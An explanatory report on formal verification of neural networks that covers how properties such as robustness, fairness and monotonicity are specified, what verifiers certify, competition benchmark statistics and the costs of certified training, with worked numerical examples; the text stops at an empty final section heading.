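# Choosing Useful Properties to Verify for Neural Networks

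## What it means to verify a property of a neural network

Neural network verification is a field of computer science that tries to prove or refute exact mathematical statements about what a trained neural network does. It grew out of program verification, which *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces to a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing proved that a short program computes factorials. Engineers normally judge a neural network by running it on examples and counting the errors. A verifier is a program that takes a network and a statement about its behaviour, and tries either to prove the statement for every input in some set, including inputs nobody has tried, or to find an input for which the statement is false.

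For verification, a neural network is a function f. It takes a list of n numbers (such as the pixels of an image, the sensor readings of an aircraft, or the fields of a loan application) and returns a list of m numbers, often one score for each possible label or action. Training has already fixed the network's weights, so the same input always gives the same output.

A property of f is a precise statement that is either true or false of it. Most of the properties that verifiers handle have one form:

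for every x: if P(x), then Q(f(x))

P is the precondition, which fixes the inputs the property covers. Q is the postcondition, which fixes what the output must satisfy for those inputs. One of the oldest test cases in the field is a network that advises an aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes near. It scores each manoeuvre and recommends the one with the lowest score. Albarghouthi describes one of its properties: if the other aircraft is slow and at least 55,947 feet away, and the network's own aircraft is fast, then the score for doing nothing must be below 1500. The part before "then" is P, and the rest is Q.

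A counterexample is an input x for which P(x) is true and Q(f(x)) is false. One counterexample refutes the property, but testing can prove it only by covering every input for which P(x) is true. A specification is a set of such properties that together define what a system must do.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Albarghouthi's smallest example has one input, one output and two steps. The first step doubles the input and adds 1. The second replaces a negative result with zero and leaves any other result alone, an operation that engineers call a ReLU (rectified linear unit) and use throughout real networks. Together the two steps give

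f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1)

Suppose the precondition is that x lies between 0 and 1. Then 2x + 1 lies between 1 and 3, and the ReLU leaves it unchanged because it is never negative, so the output lies in [1, 3]. This proves that "the output is at least 0.5" holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range. "The output is at most 2" is false. Any x above 0.5 is a counterexample, and a single one, such as x = 0.8, which gives 2.6, is enough to disprove the property.

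Many verifiers instead write down the conditions a counterexample would have to meet, then show that no input meets them all. A counterexample to "at least 0.5" would need 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and max(0, 2x + 1) < 0.5. The second condition requires x < −0.25, which contradicts the first, so no counterexample exists. The yearly competition for verifiers states its problems as conditions on a counterexample, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

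At x = 0.5, the output of f is 2. If the input changes by at most 0.1, the output stays between 1.8 and 2.2, so it changes by at most 0.2. A robustness property that allows a change of 0.2 therefore holds, while one that allows only 0.1 fails, with x = 0.6 as a counterexample. Even for the same network and the same range of inputs, whether f counts as robust depends on the tolerance someone chose.

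(The tolerance of 0.2 leaves no slack, which is awkward on a real computer. Ordinary double-precision arithmetic puts f(0.6) − f(0.5) at about 0.20000000000000018, just over the limit. Verifiers often reason about exact real numbers while networks run on rounded ones, and Ladner and colleagues concede that a counterexample extremely close to the boundary can change status with the numerical details of the run.)

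### What a verifier's answer is worth

A verifier reports a proof, reports a violation, or stops without an answer, for example because it runs out of time. It is sound if every property it reports as proved is true. It is complete if it always returns a proof when the property is true and a real counterexample when it is false. These definitions follow Liu, Strong and colleagues' (2019) survey, *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, instead count freedom from false alarms as part of soundness and use "completeness" for the guarantee that the verifier eventually stops. It matters which definition a tool's developers use, because a tool that is sound in the survey's sense may still report violations that do not exist.

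Incompleteness usually comes from approximations that save time. Suppose the example network had a final step that subtracts 2x. For x between 0 and 1, the output would then always be exactly 1, so "the output is at least 0.5" would be true. A simple verifier that tracks only ranges finds that the original output lies in [1, 3] and that 2x lies in [0, 2]. Because it does not record that both depend on the same x, it can conclude only that the difference lies in [−1, 3]. That range includes values below 0.5, so the verifier returns "unknown".

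Cutting the input range into quarters fixes this. For x between 0 and 0.25, the first part lies in [1, 1.5] and 2x lies in [0, 0.5], so the difference is at least 0.5. The other three quarters give the same bound. Splitting a problem and bounding each piece is called branch and bound. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, combines it with much tighter bounds than these. A complete verifier for ReLU networks is possible, at least in principle. Bollig (2026) proves in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* that an algorithm can decide any property of these networks written with linear inequalities and the usual logical connectives, though it may take a long time on a large network.

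Anyone can check a claimed violation by running the network once on the counterexample, but there is no such quick check for a claimed proof. The competition's organisers also don't generally know the right answer to a problem beforehand. When two tools disagree, Ladner and colleagues therefore require the one that claims a violation to produce an input that violates the property. Tools earn 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one.

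### How a proof differs from a test

Developers usually keep some labelled examples out of training and test the finished network on them. The resulting success rate supports a statistical estimate of how the network will perform on more inputs of the same kind, but it does not establish how the network will behave on any particular input outside the test set.

Testing can miss a failure even in the small network. The property "for x between 0 and 1, the output is at most 2.999" is false only for x above 0.9995, which is 1/2000 of the interval. A hundred test inputs drawn uniformly at random would all pass about 95% of the time. A verifier that computes the output range [1, 3] reveals the failure because the maximum, 3, exceeds 2.999. The output reaches 3 at x = 1, which is therefore a counterexample.

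Testing cannot cover every possible input to a network of realistic size. Liu and colleagues call the input space "effectively infinite". The standard images of handwritten digits, for example, have 784 pixels each. If each pixel can take only two values, its own and the next shade of grey, the neighbourhood of a single image contains 2^784 images, a number with 237 digits. That is too many to test one by one, so a proof has to cover them all together.

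A proof covers every input that satisfies P, but no others, and it establishes only Q. For example, a network could label a dog photograph "cat" and still be proven to give the same label to every input in the photograph's neighbourhood. The held-out test would have caught this error, despite its gaps.

### Robustness and fairness as formulas

Local robustness is the property that inputs close to a given input get the same, or nearly the same, output. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write it, for a known input x₀, as

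for every x: if ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, then ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ δ

The double bars denote distance, commonly measured as the largest change in any single coordinate. For an image, this means no pixel's value may change by more than ε. The hand-worked example above used x₀ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, with δ = 0.2 and then δ = 0.1. For a classifier, people usually care about the label and not the exact scores, so Liu and colleagues give a different postcondition, which requires the desired label's score to stay above every other label's score.

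Individual fairness is the property that two people who differ only in a protected attribute, or only slightly, get the same decision. Write h(x) for the decision that the network's output leads to, and D for the set of all admissible applications. Khedr and Shoukry (2022), in *CertiFair*, then require

for every x and x′ in D: if |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ δᵢ for every feature i, then h(x) = h(x′)

Each feature has its own allowance δᵢ. If the allowance is zero for every feature except, say, gender, which can vary freely, the formula covers pairs of people who are identical apart from gender. If income also has a small allowance, the formula also covers pairs whose incomes differ a little.

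Suppose a lender adds a protected attribute a, equal to 0 or 1, to the small network, so that the score is max(0, 2x + 1 + 0.1a). The lender approves any loan with a score of at least 2. An applicant with x = 0.48 scores 1.96 and is rejected if a = 0, but scores 2.06 and is approved if a = 1. The counterexample consists of both decisions, since neither looks wrong on its own.

### Local properties, global properties and hyperproperties

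A local property covers only a small region around one known input, as in "for x within 0.1 of 0.5, f(x) is within 0.2 of 2". A global property covers the whole input domain, as in "for every x, f(x) is at least 0". A hyperproperty compares the outputs on two or more inputs, as in "if x is at least x′, then f(x) is at least f(x′)". This last property is called monotonicity, and f has it. Albarghouthi gives the example of a house-price model, which should not lower its estimate when the floor area goes up.

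Local robustness can look like a comparison of two outputs, since f appears twice in the formula. But x₀ is known in advance, so f(x₀) is a fixed number, and a single run of the network on x is enough to tell whether x is a counterexample. Boetius and Leue point out that this breaks down once the property has to hold around every input, because there is then no fixed reference point and only a pair of inputs can expose a failure. Global robustness is therefore a hyperproperty, and so is individual fairness as Khedr and Shoukry define it. "Never negative" is global without being a hyperproperty. (Cordeiro and colleagues use "hyper-properties" more loosely, for guarantees that hold on any input and not just near the data.)

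Making a local property global can also change what it requires. Suppose a classifier had to give the same label to any two inputs within ε of each other, anywhere in the domain. Any two images can be connected by a chain of steps shorter than ε, so the classifier would have to give every image the same label, which would make it useless. Boetius and Leue discuss two solutions. One limits how much the scores may change instead of forbidding any change of label, and the other adds a label for inputs where the network is not robust. The fairness formula has the same problem when a continuous feature such as income has an allowance above zero.

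To check a hyperproperty, engineers can put two copies of the network side by side and treat them as one larger network whose input is the pair (x, x′). The comparison then becomes an ordinary property with a P and a Q, and an ordinary verifier can work on it. Khedr and Shoukry verify fairness this way. Until recently, VNN-LIB, the standard language for writing properties, could not directly express such a comparison, so users had to merge the copies into one model file first. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) sets out a new version of the language, which allows one query to refer to several applications of the same network.

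### Where the property comes from

A verifier takes the property as given. It can prove with equal rigour that f(x) is at least 0.5 on the unit interval or that it is at least −1000, but neither proof shows whether anyone needed that bound. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the engineers who designed the aircraft collision avoidance software wrote the first nine properties for its network themselves. Albarghouthi warns that even such experts might miss corner cases, and he is among the researchers who think specification is harder than verification. Most networks come with no list of properties, so someone has to choose P and Q, the radius and the tolerance, and the attributes to protect before the verifier can start. It remains open who should judge whether those choices are right, and on what grounds.

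## Why a learned network comes without a full specification

For some programs, the property to prove is obvious. Turing's factorial program only had to return the factorial of its input. Albarghouthi calls this functional correctness, meaning that the program implements some mathematical function. The definition of the factorial is a full specification because it gives the right output for every input.

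Trained networks rarely come with such a definition. The usual argument for why has four steps:

1. To prove a program functionally correct, one needs a mathematical definition of its task.
2. People train networks for tasks that nobody can define in this way.
3. Training examples do not fill the gap, because they give the right answer only at the inputs they contain.
4. A verifier can therefore prove only partial properties of a trained network, and someone has to choose them.

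Most of the networks that people worry about have no full specification. But some can be checked against a definition of correct behavior, and a few researchers have looked for ways to avoid choosing properties by hand.

### Why the weights cannot supply the definition

Bollig gives a tiny two-input network that computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) + x₂. If x₁ is the larger input, the first term is x₁ − x₂ and the total is x₁. Otherwise the first term is 0 and the total is x₂. These two cases prove functional correctness, because they show that the network always returns the larger input.

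Bollig also shows a network of the same shape with less tidy weights. It returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. He remarks that it is less clear what this one computes. For these three pairs it roughly computes the maximum, with each output within 0.25 of the larger input, but for 100 and 0 it returns 107.9.

Whether an output of 107.9 is an error depends on what the network is for. It is badly wrong if the network's owner wanted the larger of two numbers, but it might be exactly right if the network estimates the cost of shipping two parcels. A verifier could refute the property "the output is always within 0.25 of the larger input" only after someone had chosen the larger input as the standard.

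### Pedestrians and translations

Albarghouthi thinks that people use deep learning for tasks such as recognising cats and translating English into Hindi because they cannot define these tasks mathematically. Bollig adds that if we could write down when a picture shows a dog, we probably wouldn't need the network. In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Seshia, Desai and colleagues had already judged a formal specification "very hard, if not impossible" for any task in which a network imitates human perception.

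Recognition and translation lack a definition for different reasons. Almost everyone who looks at a clear street photograph agrees on whether it contains a pedestrian. Right answers exist, and a team can collect them by asking people. What nobody has is a formula over pixel values that yields the same answers. (Agreement does run out at the edges, for instance with a person on a poster or someone halfway out of a car.)

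A sentence often has no single right translation, and two good translators will word it differently. A specification would have to describe every acceptable translation, and a wording that suits a novel may be unacceptable in a contract. Asking more translators would add acceptable translations without ever completing the set.

### What the training examples settle

The training set specifies the correct outputs only for the inputs it contains, and only if the labels are correct. A property such as local robustness covers inputs outside the data set, and Cordeiro and colleagues conclude that a network cannot learn it from data alone.

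*Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) proves that if one of a network's inputs is never active during training, more data from the same range cannot teach the network how to use it. Suppose a calendar network has a separate input for each century and every training date falls in the 1900s. Adding a million more dates from the 1900s would not determine the right weight for the 2000s.

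In practice, researchers extend each example slightly by requiring local robustness around it. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this "data as specification" and describe it as an "extremely overfitted" way of learning what the network should do. In one slice of the aircraft collision-avoidance problem, the neighbourhoods of three reference points cover only 4.23% of the region where a single piece of advice applies.

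Three points are very few, and more would cover more of the input space, but small neighbourhoods cover a far smaller share of it in higher dimensions. If each of an image's 784 pixels runs from 0 to 1 and may move by 0.1 either way, the neighbourhood takes up at most 0.2^784 of the input space, or about one part in 10^548. This figure overstates the problem, because most of that space is visual noise that no camera would produce. But measuring the share of realistic images covered would require a precise definition of a realistic image, and Cordeiro and colleagues point out that in most cases there isn't one.

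### Networks whose task does have a definition

Bollig's remark about dogs assumes that anyone who can define a task can also write a good program for it. Sometimes people have the definition but still want a network, because the exact computation is slow or bulky. Ladner and colleagues describe one example, learned database indexes, which have error bounds that a verifier can check. Another example is networks that approximate the power-flow equations of an electricity grid. Seshia and colleagues mention networks that learn to sort. The output must contain exactly the items of the input in ascending order, which determines the correct answer for every list.

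Bhattacharjee and colleagues study networks that a language model wrote directly, choosing every weight from a plain-language description of the task, with no data or training. They proved 12 of 15 such networks exact on every input of a stated domain. One of the 12, which computes the day of the week, was off by one day for every date until a constant the model had written as 4 was corrected to 5. A network that checks card numbers is right on all 10^16 strings of 16 digits. The proof took a tenth of a second because it followed the 145 internal states that the digits can lead to instead of listing the strings.

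The other three networks are less clear-cut. One computes income tax and stays within $1.90 of the true amount. Another decodes a noisy signal, and the third judges the motion of random dots. Noise makes an exact answer impossible in these last two tasks, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared both networks with the best possible statistical rule.

Even the exact networks are specified only within a limited domain. The day-of-week network is correct for real dates from 1600 to 2399. For any other input, it still returns a weekday, with no warning. The shortest-path network is exact for distances up to 4,096 and reports 4,096 for every longer distance.

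This is a good counterexample to the claim that neural networks cannot have full specifications, but it weakens the argument about learned networks much less, because no learning took place. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also concede that an ordinary program is simpler for a stand-alone rule. They see a use for written networks where something requires a network, such as a fixed accelerator chip or a model that mixes learned and exact parts.

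So the task determines whether a full specification exists. Anyone choosing a property should first ask whether something already defines the right answer, because even a definition that covers only part of the domain will usually be a better standard than a generic property such as robustness.

### Ways to avoid choosing by hand

Geng and colleagues describe a chicken-and-egg problem in which people need machine learning because they cannot define a task precisely, but need a precise definition to verify what the machine has learned. They propose learning the specification too, from activation patterns, which are records of which internal units in the network switch on for inputs of a given class. They suggest that if a verified pattern covered all the data of a class, it could serve as a machine-checkable definition of that class.

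The pattern comes from the same network that the verifier is checking, so a successful proof shows that the network answers "dog" for every input that triggers the pattern, but not that those inputs are dogs. A network that had learned to look for leads and collars would have its own stable pattern, and a verifier might well prove that this pattern always leads to the answer "dog". Someone still has to judge whether the inputs that trigger the pattern are the ones people meant.

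Seshia and colleagues suggest writing the specification for the whole system. For example, an automatic emergency brake should keep the car at least some minimum distance from every obstacle while the car is moving. Engineers can state this requirement exactly without defining what a pedestrian looks like, because it refers to positions on the road rather than pixels.

A system may have a precise specification while its vision network has none. Seshia and colleagues derived constraints on a network's inputs from system-level requirements, but they say that these constraints only guide the search for counterexamples and do not amount to a specification of the network. Someone must still choose what to prove about the network.

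### How researchers sort the partial properties

Cordeiro and colleagues divide the properties that researchers verify into three categories:

- **Geometric properties** depend only on distances around known data, with no appeal to what the data mean. Local robustness is the standard example. Another is local equivalence, which requires two networks to give similar outputs near a known input.
- **Hyper-properties**, in their looser sense of the word, are guarantees for any input at all, such as global robustness.
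- **Domain-specific properties** depend on what the inputs and outputs stand for. They usually set admissible ranges for both.

Seshia and colleagues sort properties more finely, into ten classes by meaning, and warn that these overlap. They separately mark which properties are hyperproperties in the stricter sense of comparing two or more runs. The match in the right-hand column below is approximate.

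| Class in Seshia and colleagues | Example | Nearest category in Cordeiro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| System-level specification | A moving car keeps its distance from obstacles | None |
| Input-output robustness | Small changes to an image leave the label alone | Geometric near one input, hyper for all inputs |
| Input-output relations | Inputs in one range give outputs in another | Domain-specific |
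| Semantic invariance | Moving a car within the picture does not change the answer "car" | Domain-specific |
| Monotonicity | A higher income, all else equal, never costs an applicant the loan | Domain-specific and hyper |
| Fairness | A sensitive attribute does not influence the decision | Domain-specific and often hyper |
| Input assumptions | Inputs in use follow the same distribution as the training data | None |
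| Coverage criteria | A set of tests activates certain neurons | None |
| Temporal specification | A network with memory behaves correctly over a sequence | None |
| Learning algorithms | The training software implements its algorithm correctly | None |

Half of the older survey's ten classes have no counterpart in the shorter scheme, mainly because Cordeiro and colleagues classify properties of finished networks, while the older survey also covers the surrounding system, the tests and the training software. None of the ten classes covers equivalence between two networks, which the shorter scheme includes.

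The three-way scheme mixes up where a property's content comes from with how many inputs it covers, so one property can fall into two categories. Monotonicity in a loan network is domain-specific because it depends on the meaning of "income", and it is also a hyper-property because it should hold for every applicant. Seshia and colleagues avoid this by treating meaning and the number of runs as separate questions. They also note that robustness over all inputs, invariance and monotonicity need only pairs of runs, so in theory they are not much harder to verify than ordinary properties.

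The three categories still help someone choose a property, because they show how much that person has to know about the task. A geometric property requires only a known input, a distance and a tolerance. The same formula works for handwritten digits and X-rays, even if the person writing it knows nothing about medicine. In *The CAISAR Platform*, Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) say local robustness is popular for this reason, since it remains well-defined for images and text, where a functional specification is often impractical or impossible. People may also want robustness, but its popularity is weak evidence of that when it is the easiest property to write without knowing the task.

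Alberti and colleagues also blame the tools. The original VNN-LIB allowed only linear constraints on the inputs and outputs of one network. That was enough to express local robustness, but it ruled out many other properties. VNN-LIB 2.0 removes some of these limits, but someone still has to think of the properties.

### Why the search stays open

In his closing chapter, Albarghouthi calls finding the right properties one of the hardest problems in verification and the "least discussed". Three years earlier, Seshia and colleagues had found surprisingly little written about it. In 2026, *veriFIRE*, by Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, still describes defining the properties as a central challenge. The complaint has been consistent, though it comes from researchers who work on the problem and might be expected to rate it highly. It covers several difficulties that need different remedies.

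The four-step argument describes the lack of a reference function. More data and more careful labelling will ease this problem in the pedestrian case, but they won't produce a formula.

A separate obstacle is that the specification depends on the domain. Albarghouthi observes that most research on robustness uses standard numerical distances to measure change. Under these distances, a slight rotation of a photograph counts as a large change, and they make little sense for sentences or source code. Someone who knows the domain can often name a better measure, and may be able to do so even where no full definition is available.

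Disagreement about what people want is harder to fix, because no expert can settle it alone. Seshia and colleagues list several rival formulations of fairness. Suppose a lender approves all applicants who earn more than 40,000 and no others, and that 60% of applicants in one group and 30% in another earn that much. Two applicants with the same income always get the same decision, whatever their group, so the rule is individually fair with respect to group. But it violates demographic parity, which requires the same approval rate in both groups. A verifier could prove the first property and refute the second, and the lender would still have to decide which one to aim for.

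Finally, a good property for one task seldom carries over to the next. Refaeli and colleagues worked with the company Elbit Systems on an airborne infrared system that detects wildfires. Nobody has a formula for what a fire looks like on the sensor. The team got around this by planting a fire signal in real recordings that contained no fire, so that they knew the right answer by construction. They then wrote two properties:

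- If the planted signal grows stronger, the network's confidence must not fall below its original value.
- The confidence must stay above the alarm threshold for every position of the fire within a pixel, every blur that the sensor's manufacturing tolerances allow, and every signal strength in a set range.

Verifiers solved every query for the first property in under five minutes, while the second was much harder to verify. The first is also weaker than it sounds, because it compares each signal only with the original one. A confidence score that climbs and then drops most of the way back would still pass.

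Almost every detail of the second property is specific to this system. The team set the alarm threshold based on the false-alarm rate in its flight recordings, and it set the weakest signal based on simulation trials. The strongest signal came from the sensor's limits, and the manufacturer supplied the blur function. A team with a different sensor would have to determine all of these again.

The general idea behind the first property also applies to other networks. A stronger signal should not lower the confidence, just as a higher income should not cause a loan applicant to be rejected. But anyone who reuses the idea must still know which inputs it suits. A network that estimates a patient's risk from body temperature, for example, should not be monotone, since fever and hypothermia are both dangerous.

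## What robustness and fairness certify and what they miss

Specifying local robustness requires no knowledge of the task, because a labelled example provides the correct answer. If a person has labelled a photograph "dog", the postcondition is that the network classifies every image within ε of it as "dog".

A script can generate thousands of robustness properties. Ladner and colleagues describe a set of competition problems drawn from six image classifiers. The set's proposer ran a verifier on 10,000 test images for each classifier, with one property per image. The aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark in the same competition has ten properties, and engineers had to devise each one.

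Robustness also addresses a real fault. An attacker can often change a network's answer by altering an image too slightly for people to notice. The altered image is called an adversarial example. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of defences that each stopped one kind of attack until attackers switched to another. A proof of local robustness ends this cycle within the region it covers, because it rules out every adversarial example there, however the attacker searches.

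### How much of the field checks robustness

The yearly verification competition gives a rough measure. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) lists 25 benchmarks, each a set of related problems. It describes the properties in 22 of the benchmarks but does not sort them by type, so the classification below is this report's own.

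| Type of property | Benchmarks | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | ViT, VGGNet16, Traffic Signs Recognition, CIFAR100, TinyImageNet, MetaRoom, Yolo, Dist Shift, safeNLP, CORA | 10 |
| Relations between input and output that depend on the task | ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance), cGAN, NN4Sys, LinearizeNN, ml4acopf | 5 |
| Stability or safety of a controlled system | LSNC-ReLU, cersyve | 2 |
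| Robustness mixed with other types | Collins RUL CNN, Relusplitter | 2 |
| Artificial problems for testing or comparing verifiers | SoundnessBench, SAT ReLU, TLL Verify Bench | 3 |
| No description | Collins Aerospace, CCTSDB, MalBeWare | 3 |

Ten of the 22 described benchmarks check only local robustness, and two more include it. Excluding the three artificial benchmarks, the share is 12 out of 19. None of the 22 concerns fairness. A few of these classifications are debatable. In cGAN, for instance, a network generates a picture of a vehicle at a requested distance, and the distance estimated from the picture must stay close to the request. Its proposers call this robustness, but the postcondition depends on the number representing a distance.

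The teams that enter tools also vote on the benchmarks. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half the teams vote for it, and otherwise goes to an extended track. Teams have some reason to vote for problems their own tools can handle. In 2025 this did not visibly favour robustness, which accounts for 6 of the 16 regular benchmarks and 4 of the 9 extended ones.

The 2026 results change these findings only slightly. They cover all 25 earlier benchmarks and five new ones. One new benchmark checks local robustness. The other four exist only in the new VNN-LIB 2.0 format and have no published description yet, though a name like "monotonic_acasxu" suggests that at least some check properties other than robustness. All four are in the extended track, where only six of the 13 tools have a score.

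Robustness makes up a larger share when we count individual problems. The 11 robustness benchmarks supply 2,227 of the 3,618 problems in 2026, or 62%, although a single benchmark about sentences contributes 1,080 of those. The winning tool settled 94% of all problems in the regular track. Tools can therefore often answer robustness questions for networks of this size, which makes it more important to know how useful those answers are.

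### Four properties that share a name

Researchers use "robustness" for several properties. Alberti and colleagues mention two variants of the usual definition, Lipschitz robustness and strong classification robustness. Four common versions follow, for a known input x₀ and a classifier whose scores are probabilities that add up to 1.

| Name | Requirement for every x within ε of x₀ |
|---|---|
| Classification robustness | The correct label has the highest score |
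| Strong classification robustness | The correct label's score is at least η |
| Standard robustness | ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ δ |
| Lipschitz robustness | ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x₀‖ |

Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness. If the input changes by at most ε, the output changes by at most L · ε, so standard robustness holds with δ = L · ε. In the network max(0, 2x + 1), the output changes by at most twice the change in the input, so L = 2 works. With ε = 0.1, this gives δ = 0.2, the tolerance that held in the worked example.

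Standard robustness does not guarantee Lipschitz robustness with a small L. For example, a network's output might be 0 up to x = 0.5, rise to 0.2 by x = 0.5001 and then stay there. The output never changes by more than 0.2, so the network has standard robustness with δ = 0.2 at any radius. But around x₀ = 0.5, it has Lipschitz robustness only if L is at least 2,000.

Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness when the threshold η is above 0.5, because two labels can't both have more than half the total score. The implication fails at η = 0.4, since the correct label could score 0.42 and a wrong one 0.5. Classification robustness doesn't imply strong classification robustness for any η above 0.4, because the correct label could rank first with a score of 0.4 while two others score 0.3 each.

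Neither standard robustness nor classification robustness implies the other. Suppose a network with two labels gives a photograph of a dog a "dog" score of 0.53, and standard robustness allows the score to change by at most δ = 0.1. A small change to the image that lowers the score to 0.49 satisfies standard robustness but flips the label. A change that raises the score to 0.95 violates standard robustness but keeps the label. Standard robustness does protect the label when the network is confident enough, because a score that starts at 0.9 can't fall below 0.8 without exceeding δ.

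A flip from 0.53 to 0.49 may not be a fault, because a sensible observer might also waver if the photograph is blurred enough. But a sudden jump from 0.53 to 0.95 matters to anyone who uses the score itself, for example to decide whether a person should check the answer.

Benchmark designers also define their own versions of robustness. The Yolo benchmark tests an object detector, which draws boxes around the things it finds. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the property holds if at least one box still identifies the original object with enough confidence. A detector that meets this condition passes even if it also reports three objects that aren't there. Calling a network "certified robust" therefore means little without the formula that was verified.

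### Who picks the radius

The formula still requires a choice of ε, and the competition's benchmarks show little agreement on it. The ViT benchmark uses 1/255, one step on the usual 255-step brightness scale. The traffic-sign benchmark uses five radii from 1 to 15 for each image. MetaRoom, which tests indoor robots, measures change by camera movement and gives 0.01 mm and 0.00025° as examples, which are surely smaller than the shaking of a real robot's camera.

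Some proposers chose the radius to make the problem hard. In ml4acopf, a network predicts settings for an electricity grid, and the proposers adjusted both the size of the disturbance and the permitted error by checking whether a standard attack could easily find a counterexample. The ViT team threw out every image on which an attack succeeded or a basic verifier succeeded quickly. This is sensible in a contest, where easy problems don't show which tools are better. But a radius chosen this way is unrelated to the disturbances the network will meet in use, so it is unsuitable for a real specification.

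Cullen and colleagues point out that even a large certified radius is hard to interpret. If the radius is 2, all the other examples in the data set may lie within that distance, or none may. A radius is easier to defend when something outside the network determines it, such as the measurement error that a manufacturer states for a sensor. Photographs vary in lighting, angle and much else, so no single number can determine the radius for them.

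The choice of distance matters as much as the size of the allowed change. Suppose a proof covers every change of at most 0.1 per pixel to a 784-pixel image, including changing every pixel by 0.1, which has a Euclidean size of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. The proof does not cover an attacker who changes one pixel by 0.11, even though that change is about 25 times smaller in Euclidean distance.

Cullen and colleagues give the general rule for the family of distances called ℓp, in which p = 2 is Euclidean distance and p = ∞ is the largest change in any coordinate. For inputs with d coordinates, a certificate of radius r in ℓp guarantees safety in ℓq only up to

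min(d^(1/q − 1/p), 1) · r

With p = 2, q = ∞ and d = 784, the factor is 1/28. Against an attacker who can change every pixel, a Euclidean certificate of radius 1.4 therefore guarantees robustness only to changes of up to 0.05 per pixel. The attacker can choose the distance measure, so a defender who proves robustness under one measure also has to check which attacks the others allow.

### When the correct answer changes inside the region

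Robustness requires the network to give every input in a neighbourhood the label of the neighbourhood's centre. This is correct only if the true label is the same throughout the neighbourhood, which the formula does not ensure.

In a scan of faint handwriting, the paper might have a pixel value of 1 and the ink 0.92, on a scale from 0 to 1. A 1 and a 7 would then differ by at most 0.08 at any pixel, although a person could still tell them apart. Since the 7 is within 0.1 of the 1, a proof of robustness around the 1 with ε = 0.1 would also prove that the network reads the 7 as a 1.

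The same thing could happen on a road at night, where a pedestrian in dark clothes might differ from the background by no more than eight shades out of 255. Researchers commonly use a radius of 8/255, which would put the photograph with the pedestrian inside the neighbourhood of the photograph of the empty road. A proof of robustness around the empty road would then prove that the network fails to detect the pedestrian.

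At ε = 0.5 or above, no network can label both a 1 and a 7 correctly and be robust around both. A uniform mid-grey image is within 0.5 of every possible image, so the network would have to give it both labels.

Euclidean distance has a different weakness. It can be larger for a harmless change than for one that alters the digit. In an image of a white 1, the black background might fill 676 of the 784 pixels. Brightening the whole background by 0.2 moves the image by 0.2 × √676 = 5.2, and nobody would mistake the digit. Turning 16 black pixels white moves it by only √16 = 4, but that is enough for a bar eight pixels long and two thick, which is roughly what a 1 needs to become a 7. Any neighbourhood large enough to include the brightened 1 therefore also includes the 7.

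Measuring the largest change at any pixel ranks this pair correctly, with 0.2 for the background and 1 for the bar. But it also assigns a distance of 1, the maximum possible, to shifting a crisp digit sideways by one pixel. Faults like these have led some researchers to consider perturbations that aren't defined by pixel distance, such as rotations and rewordings.

The problem also arises with sensor data. In the Collins RUL benchmark, a network estimates the remaining life of an aircraft component from sensor readings. Some of the benchmark's robustness properties let several readings change by up to 40%. If such a change is a sign of wear, the component's remaining life has changed too, and a network that correctly changes its estimate may violate the property. The benchmark also contains monotonicity properties for shifts of 5% to 20%, which let the estimate change as long as it moves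 in the right direction. Monotonicity looks like the better property for readings that carry information about wear.

### What certified training costs

Networks from ordinary training seldom pass robustness verification at useful radii, so researchers change the training. In certified training, each step tracks ranges of values through the layers to compute an upper bound on the network's error over the whole neighbourhood of a training image. Training then lowers that bound along with the ordinary error.

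Ladner and colleagues give recent figures for image classifiers trained this way. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, TinyImageNet has 200 classes, and CNN-7 is a type of image network. The verifier had 1,000 seconds per image.

| Data and radius | Network | Correct on unaltered images | Correct and proved robust | Verifier timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
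| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

When the radius grows from 2/255 to 8/255, CNN-7's accuracy on unaltered images falls by 26 percentage points, leaving about 43% of them misclassified. These results don't show the full loss of accuracy because they include no baseline from the same networks after ordinary training. An owner who expects constant attacks might accept that error rate, but in most other uses the errors on ordinary images would do far more harm than the attacks.

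At a radius of 8/255, the network classifies at least 20% of the test images correctly even though a counterexample exists within the radius. This is the share left after subtracting the proved images and the timeouts from the correctly classified ones. A faster verifier could not prove the network robust on these images.

At 2/255 the verifier matters more, and the results don't show whether the wide or the narrow network is more robust. The proved share is 60% for the wide network and 66% for the narrow one, but if every input that timed out were robust, the wide network would reach 74.61% and the narrow one 72.62%.

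Wanting a proof can also restrict a network's design. The ViT benchmark uses vision transformers, which are hard to verify, so it limits them to two or three layers. These networks label only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, though training them to resist attacks may account for some of the lost accuracy.

### A certificate for an input nobody has labelled

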